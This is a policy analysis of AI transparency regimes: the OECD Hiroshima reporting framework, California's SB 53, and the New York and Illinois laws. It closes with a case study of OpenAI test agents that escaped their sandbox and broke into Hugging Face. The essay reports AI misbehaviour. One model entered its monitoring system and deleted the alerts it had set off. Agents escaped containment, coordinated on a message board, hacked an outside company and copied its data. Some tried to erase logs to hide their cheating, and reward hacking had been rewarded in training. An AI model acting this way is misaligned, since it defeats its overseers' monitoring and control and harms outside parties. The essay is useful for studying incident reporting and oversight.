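The two reports are easier to compare on simpler questions. Both companies answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to identify risks, and both said they train staff on joining and every year after. Because these answers are the same, they would be of little use to a regulator deciding which company to inspect. A question has to be narrow enough to produce comparable answers and demanding enough that careful and careless companies would answer it differently. For example, the Foundation Model Transparency Index asks how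 a developer acquires its training data, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists five kinds of source in response.

### The Brookings assessment

In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues published the most detailed outside review of the first cycle, for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. They read the 24 reports then available, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed civil society representatives and some of the framework's designers and users. They recruited the 110 survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample does not represent the industry as a whole. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the review's ten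 authors had joined Amazon Web Services by publication. The review still criticizes how large developers answered.

The assessment's main positive finding is that writing a report can help a company work out who is responsible for which risks, find gaps in its policies and get its technical, legal and executive staff to use the same terms. Companies also hoped that a report would improve their reputation with customers and potential recruits. These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them comes largely from companies that chose to take part. The survey included a question on whether the exercise had encouraged changes to those companies' internal policies, but the assessment does not report how many answered yes.

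Bogen and colleagues found that the form's flexibility made it easier for very different organisations to take part but harder for readers to compare them. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Eight answered mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, which use AI systems or offer them to others. About a third linked extensively to outside sources. Many answers did not distinguish practices already in place from those a company was planning or trying out, and few gave figures showing whether a practice worked.

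OpenAI's account of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is more specific than most. The company says that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined GPT-4o before its release, but the results are in a separate system card.

The wording of the questions was partly to blame, because many asked whether an organisation does something without asking exactly what it does. Companies could therefore confirm that they had a privacy policy and say little about how it worked. Bogen and colleagues also observe that developers under intense public scrutiny have the most capacity to answer in detail, but may give less detail and refer readers to documents they control. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, published by the legal news service MLex, Hersey (2025) likewise attributed some of the wide variation between reports to the unstructured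 form.

The assessment recommends separate guidance for model developers, deployers and smaller companies, along with a mix of structured and open questions. Companies should answer within the form, explain any links, provide some quantitative measures and state which practices they have already implemented. They should also say who, if anyone, has independently audited part of the report and what the auditor found. For vague subjects, the OECD could set minimum expectations, such as stating who has the authority to make decisions in high-risk situations. Companies could update their answers after a major incident or a large jump in capability instead of on a fixed date.

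### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. OECD (2026) describes a simpler and more structured form that distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. The revision also takes account of AI agents. These changes respond to the recommendations on roles and structure.

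The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* does less to meet the request for figures. It includes tick-box questions and a field in which organisations list only the tools and metrics they currently use. This restriction helps separate real practices from plans, but a developer can name a metric without giving its score. Tick-boxes make answers easier to count, which is useful for a survey of industry practice, but they may hide differences that open answers would show.

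The recommendation on audits also appears to have had little effect. The OECD does not list audit disclosure among the main changes, and it still does not verify what companies submit. Its website lets readers search the reports by keyword, country and reporting period, but the assessment had recommended filters for company size, type of organisation and subject. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports each year, which is often enough for describing company policy but too slow for reporting incidents. It published 31 of the 35 reports for 2026 on 2 October, including some that it assigned to the second quarter.

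Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate "lite" version for organisations with limited capacity, so that the OECD could keep its expectations for everyone else. The OECD instead simplified the main form and directed each organisation to the questions for its role. This could achieve the same result if the questions for model developers are demanding enough.

More organisations reported in 2026 than in 2025, but many that had pledged to report had not done so. The OECD named 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new version, and about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the OECD's list by the end of November. OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere had reported as pledged, and Anthropic had reported although it was not among the 55. An unnamed American entry is probably Google's, since Google's 2025 report is also listed without a name. Mistral AI and Amazon had pledged but not yet reported for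 2026, while Meta and xAI had done neither. Nine of the 25 organisations from the first cycle had not reported again, although the original rules called for a new report within 12 months.

Ten of the 35 reports for 2026 came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had no participants in 2025. This increase and Japan's large share of the first cycle suggest that participation depends heavily on which governments promote the scheme.

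### Participation or precision

The OECD has good reasons to keep the form flexible. The organisations that answer it range from developers of frontier models to consultancies with fewer than ten employees, and detailed questions about model training would be meaningless to many of them. Because the scheme is voluntary, each difficult question also gives companies another reason not to take part. The OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, a guest essay that need not reflect the organisation's official view, argues that voluntary schemes can adapt more easily than binding rules. The OECD issued a revised version of the framework less than 16 months after the first, which lends this argument some support.

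Broad participation also gives governments a picture of common practice. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* concluded from the first 20 reports that developers of highly capable models use capability thresholds to trigger extra safeguards, and that few organisations have adopted technical tools for tracing AI-generated content. Findings like these could help an official judge whether a new rule would be realistic, even if the individual reports were hard to compare. However, organisations that volunteer to report may be more careful than others.

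Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. The concern is reasonable, because a company that admits to a weakness would probably score below one that describes its policies in general terms. But Bogen and colleagues point out that companies with good practices gain little reputation from reporting unless there is some basis for comparison. A regulator could compare the reports privately, but it would still need answers precise enough to compare.

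The OECD would probably lose some participants if it asked more precise questions. Most of the companies that the transparency index's researchers approached in 2025 did not submit a report, though the prospect of a public score may have deterred some. But for oversight of frontier AI, a few complete answers from the largest developers are more useful than dozens from application companies and consultancies. Version 2.0 lets the OECD ask model developers harder questions without burdening other participants. The OECD could ask when an outside auditor last examined the security of a developer's weights and what the developer changed as a result. Some answers would be unsafe to publish, so the OECD would need a confidential channel alongside the public form.

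The remaining difficulty is that developers may not be willing to answer. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they buy AI products or award funding. The Hiroshima process has a Friends Group of supportive governments, which had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026 (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Their combined purchasing power could be considerable. Without such an incentive, a developer that dislikes a precise question can give a vague answer or leave the scheme.

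## California's reporting law and its successors in New York and Illinois

California requires large AI companies to report, whereas the G7's scheme is voluntary. Governor Newsom signed the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois then passed laws on the same model. All three laws require developers to publish safety documents but let them decide most of the contents.

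### Which companies and which risks SB 53 covers

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

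The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model even though neither stage alone would have exceeded the threshold.

The revenue test exempts a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales from most of the duties, however capable its model is. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies, but it acknowledged in the act's findings that their models might later pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the act's definitions.

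The act deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
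- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage. The words "single incident" narrow it further. If a model carried out a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but a developer could argue that no incident came near the threshold.

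### What developers must disclose

| Duty | Who must comply | Who receives the information | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones only | The public | By the time of deployment |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
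| Incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Notice of imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

#### The framework and the release report

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and its response to incidents. The act does not set a threshold, name a test or specify how much risk is acceptable. For example, the company must describe its approach to using third parties for assessment, but the act does not directly require it to use any, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

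A committee analysis told the California State Assembly that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Yet the act's findings call for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective". SB 53 made reporting mandatory but did little to standardize it. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored vary greatly in quality, and a developer can satisfy the act without matching the best of them.

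Every frontier developer's transparency report must include a fixed set of facts, covering the developer's website and contact method and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. These facts are easy to compare but reveal almost nothing about how dangerous the model is. Large developers also have a more flexible requirement to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, the results, the extent of third-party involvement and any other steps they took to follow the framework. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains this information.

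The act doesn't require developers to publish the conditions under which they run their tests, so two developers could report passing the same biology test under very different conditions and both comply.

The act largely settles whether an experimental release counts as deployment, the question behind the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late system card. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been released publicly under this law and had crossed the computing threshold, it would probably have needed a report on the first day.

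#### Internal use and incidents

Developers do not have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Instead, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Inside Global Tech (2025) noted that the act does not define "internal use." The act also requires only a summary of whatever assessment the developer made, so the summary will be superficial if the assessment was.

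For incident reports, by contrast, the act defines what counts. A developer must report:

- unauthorised access to, or theft or modification of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

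Under the first item, a developer that discovers that a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model does not have to report it until someone is hurt. Only the deception item covers events that have not yet caused harm. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) called this a high bar for reporting. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in 2026, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, Newsom asked for proposals to lower it.

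An incident report can be brief. The Office's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define "discover" because the act does not. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office has no duty to review these reports.

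#### Protection for employees who speak up

Developers may not retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. The statute requires this channel only of large developers, although a client alert, National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), describes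 it as a requirement for every frontier developer.

SB 53 relies heavily on these protections. An outsider can compare a company's framework with its system card, but usually only an employee can tell whether the company did what either document describes. Employees outside safety roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

#### Redactions and penalties

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The act creates no procedure for the Office to request the full text, though the Attorney General could seek it in a lawsuit.

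A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, or does not follow that framework. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as large. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

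The act excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no matching exception for a developer that departs from its framework. A developer can thus be liable for breaking a rule it had no obligation to adopt, which gives it a reason to write loose rules.

### Why California left the content to developers

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), Newsom called SB 1047 well-intentioned but not the best approach, and announced a working group whose recommendations became the basis for SB 53. SB 1047 had a section on third-party audits that SB 53 left out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

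*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives the fullest defence of the working group's approach, which Bommasani and colleagues called "trust but verify". They argue that regulating early may lock in ineffective policies, while regulating late leaves the public exposed. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so under SB 53 they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Officials check what the companies claim, and legislators use the evidence to write better rules later.

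There was some reason to trust companies with the design, since better tests might soon have replaced any that California wrote into law in 2025. There was also a political reason, because the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed even the lighter bill. The Chamber of Progress complained that it made companies prepare for "hypothetical risks".

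The act provides much less for verification. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises it for creating no dedicated regulator and spreading functions among existing bodies. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but the act gives it no express power to inspect a company or test a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the act has no provision for emergency response, so officials who learned from a report that a catastrophe was imminent would need authority from another law to act. The advocacy group was arguing against copying SB 53 nationally, but the act's text clearly contains no such provision.

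### The first year

Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, which had been in force for a month. By December more evidence was available, though mostly from what companies had published. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document for complying with the act like the one Anthropic has. Outsiders cannot count the confidential submissions, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law.

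The state has had little to publish so far. Early in the year, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system, and its website gave developers contact details to use in the meantime. The Office's first annual summary of incidents and the Attorney General's summary of whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. Both will aggregate and anonymise the information, so readers will not be able to use them to compare companies. The number of people at the Office who work on these reports does not appear to be public. The Office has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie study while at the University of Oxford.

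The public evidence on enforcement comes mainly from complaints by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, about OpenAI.

#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

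The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its own safety framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. If it had not, it broke a promise that SB 53 had made binding five weeks earlier.

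OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It argued that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

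The test results that OpenAI published do not establish whether the model had crossed whatever threshold the company had in mind. The model succeeded in 80 per cent of simulated network attack scenarios, compared with about 53 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that its performance across them suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". During one exercise the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had set off. But it solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular, and it did no better than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests of AI research and engineering.

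OpenAI applied the cybersecurity half of its rule more cautiously than the autonomy half. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. On autonomy, where it also had no definitive test, it accepted indirect evidence that the model fell short. That may have been reasonable, but a reader of the original framework could not have predicted it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI should have either followed it or changed it before the release. Under SB 53, changing it would have required only publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

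The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. There is still no public sign of a case, so no court has decided whose reading is right. Calvin questioned OpenAI's compliance again in July, after its agents broke out of a test environment. He told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the framework's "Critical" cybersecurity criteria, which require further safeguards before development continues.

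#### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assess each model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and then to place it in one of three risk tiers in each category. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

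This complaint is stronger than the February one because anyone can check the system cards for the tiers. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, and their results. OpenAI responded that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so readers cannot find the missing information there.

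When a company has two overlapping frameworks, officials may not know which one it must follow. The Attorney General could resolve this by bringing a case or by telling developers to identify a single binding document. In August, the state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) warned OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, but it referred to consumer protection laws, which do not depend on SB 53.

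The allegations do show that outsiders can use SB 53 to challenge a developer's broken commitment as a possible violation of law. Breaking the White House or Seoul pledges risked embarrassment at most, but OpenAI now has to defend its reading of its own words as a matter of law. However, the Midas Project made both complaints without special access, and the public record contains no comparable check by the state.

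### What New York and Illinois added

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, amendments by the state's governor brought the two closer, and their scope is now largely identical. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, sees the three laws as apparently coordinated, with shared definitions and core duties and new provisions from each state.

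| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed on 6 July 2026 |
| Main addition | Published frameworks and transparency reports | Incident notices within 72 hours instead of 15 days | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Oversight | Divided among existing state bodies | A dedicated office, with which developers must register | An independent auditor examines the developer's safety practices |

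New York's office most directly addresses the criticism that nobody in California is assigned to read everything. Registration also tells officials which companies the law covers. Without it, they would have to rely on the companies' own statements about computing power. The shorter deadline may affect practice elsewhere, since a developer that has written a notice for New York within three days gains little by waiting another twelve days to send it to California. But faster notice helps only with incidents that the law covers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also notes that the RAISE Act lacks whistleblower protections, which California's law includes.

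The Illinois audit is the larger departure from California's law, and Dunne says no other American jurisdiction requires one. It could reveal whether a developer follows its own framework, which outsiders can rarely see. But its value will depend on what the framework contains. A company that promised little could pass while one that promised more failed, and a government that looked only at those results would draw the wrong conclusion.

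Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, raised this conflict of interest even though she was behind both auditor laws that Newsom had just signed. One, AB 1405, will require auditors to register with the state from 2029 and bars them from checking their own earlier work. The other, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for verification bodies. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires developers to obtain an audit. Illinois, by contrast, has made audits compulsory.

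### The objection that these laws compel speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement, the Supreme Court allowed states to require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject. The state must then usually show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that test.

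Reporting laws can fail on First Amendment grounds. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that requirements in two of the state's laws were probably unconstitutional for this reason. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a child-safety law that made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. California's legislature has since passed a bill that drops this requirement, according to Mondaq's *California Legislation* (2026). *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech.

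A developer could use both rulings to challenge SB 53. The act makes the developer publish its view on whether a model might contribute to 50 deaths, a prediction on which experts disagree. Sending the material to officials in confidence might not solve the problem, because the child-safety assessments were also confidential.

The design of their laws gives the states a reasonable answer. SB 53 lets a developer state its own conclusions, even that catastrophic risk is negligible. It covers the behaviour of the developer's own product, such as whether a model can help build a weapon. In the two Ninth Circuit cases, the state was asking companies to judge other people's lawful speech, which raised the suspicion that it wanted some of that speech removed. The legislature also tied SB 53's duties to public safety in the act's findings. These differences don't guarantee that the states would win,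 because the law in *X Corp.* also let companies write their own policies, and the court still objected to making them report on the subject.

The fixed part of the transparency report is the safest, because release dates and supported languages are plain facts. Questions about how many times a company ran a test, or which tools the model could use, would probably be safe for the same reason. Asking every developer to rate its model's danger on a common scale would be harder to defend.

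### Pressure to fill in the content

In the Carnegie study, published on 10 November 2026, Singer and colleagues treat several of SB 53's open questions as choices for California to make as it implements the law, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information by urgency. They expect these early choices to shape the state's approach for years. They call for a stronger system of outside evaluation and for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. They are also concerned that AI that fully automates AI research could make capabilities advance much faster than oversight.

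The study's writers are well informed but not detached. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also worked on the California report that gave SB 53 its design. Tino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. These ties are a reason to give somewhat less weight to their judgement that SB 53 is a "critical first step", though they also list what the law lacks.

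Some of these choices may need new legislation. The act expressly allows the Office of Emergency Services to make regulations only to accept federal incident-reporting rules at least as strict as California's. It doesn't authorise the Office to prescribe the contents of a framework. Officials could publish guidance or a model form, and the Attorney General could refuse to treat a vague framework as compliant, but developers could contest either step in court.

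California's government has begun to move away from SB 53's original approach. On 18 September, nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including independent verification of the frameworks that SB 53 requires. OpenAI had itself asked for amendments in August, including a duty to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The agencies' recommendations, released on 18 November, propose that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, and that independent bodies test models throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model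 in an emergency.

Baseline standards would address the main weakness of SB 53, since developers would no longer set every threshold officials use to judge them. They would also bring back the risk Singer and colleagues describe, of locking in an ineffective rule too early. The state could reduce that risk by standardising the facts developers report before it standardises the tests they run. Newsom has raised the possibility of a special legislative session on AI, but he leaves office in January 2027, so the decision may fall to his successor unless Congress overrides the state laws first.

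## The 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. California's incident reporting rules had been in force for six months, and state officials said OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

### Who learned what, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in the customer versions and confined the agents to an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The agents found a way out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test exercises, and broke into its systems to get them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents reached some internal data and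 copied four private collections of code. According to OpenAI's August technical report, nobody had intended the attack, and a research model that the company never planned to release was responsible for much of it.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned, and how |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | It saw agents using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission |
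| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | An alert led them to agents probing the internal network, and they advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | After an outage, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | It detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face announced the breach |
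| 20 July | OpenAI, then Hugging Face | OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI announced its role |
| 10 August | California legislators | A state official told them the breach fell below the reporting threshold |
| By 18 September | EU authorities | OpenAI had notified them |

OpenAI's staff therefore had relevant evidence seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. The company took the compromised service offline on 5 July and told the software's supplier about the flaw the next day. But it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI wrote that the significance of the agents' messages had not been apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response, and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Its investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded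 agents for exploiting their environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI may have contacted California privately. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes a company spokesperson as telling Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. If OpenAI did contact the state, it did more than SB 53 required, at least as the state reads the law.

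### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 makes developers report "critical safety incidents", and an event has to satisfy one of four clauses to count.

| Clause | Facts of the breach | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or theft or modification of, model weights, resulting in death or injury | The agents entered other systems and nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | Financial harm was limited | No |
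| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI had arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents tried to conceal what they had done, during a test of hacking ability | Arguable |

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI examined the deception clause shortly after the breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They were unsure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task. OpenAI later found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or logs so that the evaluator would not notice they had cheated, which makes deception more likely.

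The condition about testing is also easier to satisfy than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena thought the condition was arguably met.

The hardest condition is that the incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach arguably did, because OpenAI's own report describes the agents' abilities as a "critical shift in the security landscape". But almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes some future catastrophe slightly more likely, and the breach itself fell far short of mass injury. California took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the breach "did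 not meet the threshold", and the Office later said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical terms, so their laws would probably have produced the same result. New York's shorter deadline would not change this, because it applies only to incidents that must be reported.

A deeper problem with the deception clause is that a developer often can't tell whether an incident meets it without investigating first. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law should not require this information in advance, because incident reporting is supposed to produce it. They would make loss of control and model theft reportable even when nobody is harmed, along with events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose a security failure.

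Yet officials would have learned very little from a report under SB 53, even if the law had applied. If the filing period had begun on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to file a short statement, two weeks after it told the public. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been similar incidents before.

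OpenAI's August report answered some of these questions. OpenAI also gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to study the agents' behaviour, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. These limits excluded the warning signs in May and the company's own decisions, which matter most to a regulator. State attorneys general have since turned to other powers. Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena, and California's announced an investigation.

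### Notice to the European Union

OpenAI notified the EU of the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. This is because the Act's duties apply once a company has placed a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, and the model that did most of the damage was never for sale. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that OpenAI was already releasing. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the breach.

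The European response differs most from California's in that the notice led to further questions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations, voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed on 14 October that the Office had sent such requests but did not name the companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Office's powers extend this far, because the Act has an exemption for research.

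### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US federal law required a notice. CNA explains that public companies must disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors, and that state laws cover stolen personal data, but neither rule covers dangerous behaviour by a model as such.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee in late November, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session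 ended in January.

The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. California's exclusion is narrower and removes only tests designed to provoke deception. Supporters could reasonably reply that the agents left the test when they entered Hugging Face's systems, which were not part of it, but a company's lawyers would have good reason to contest that reading.

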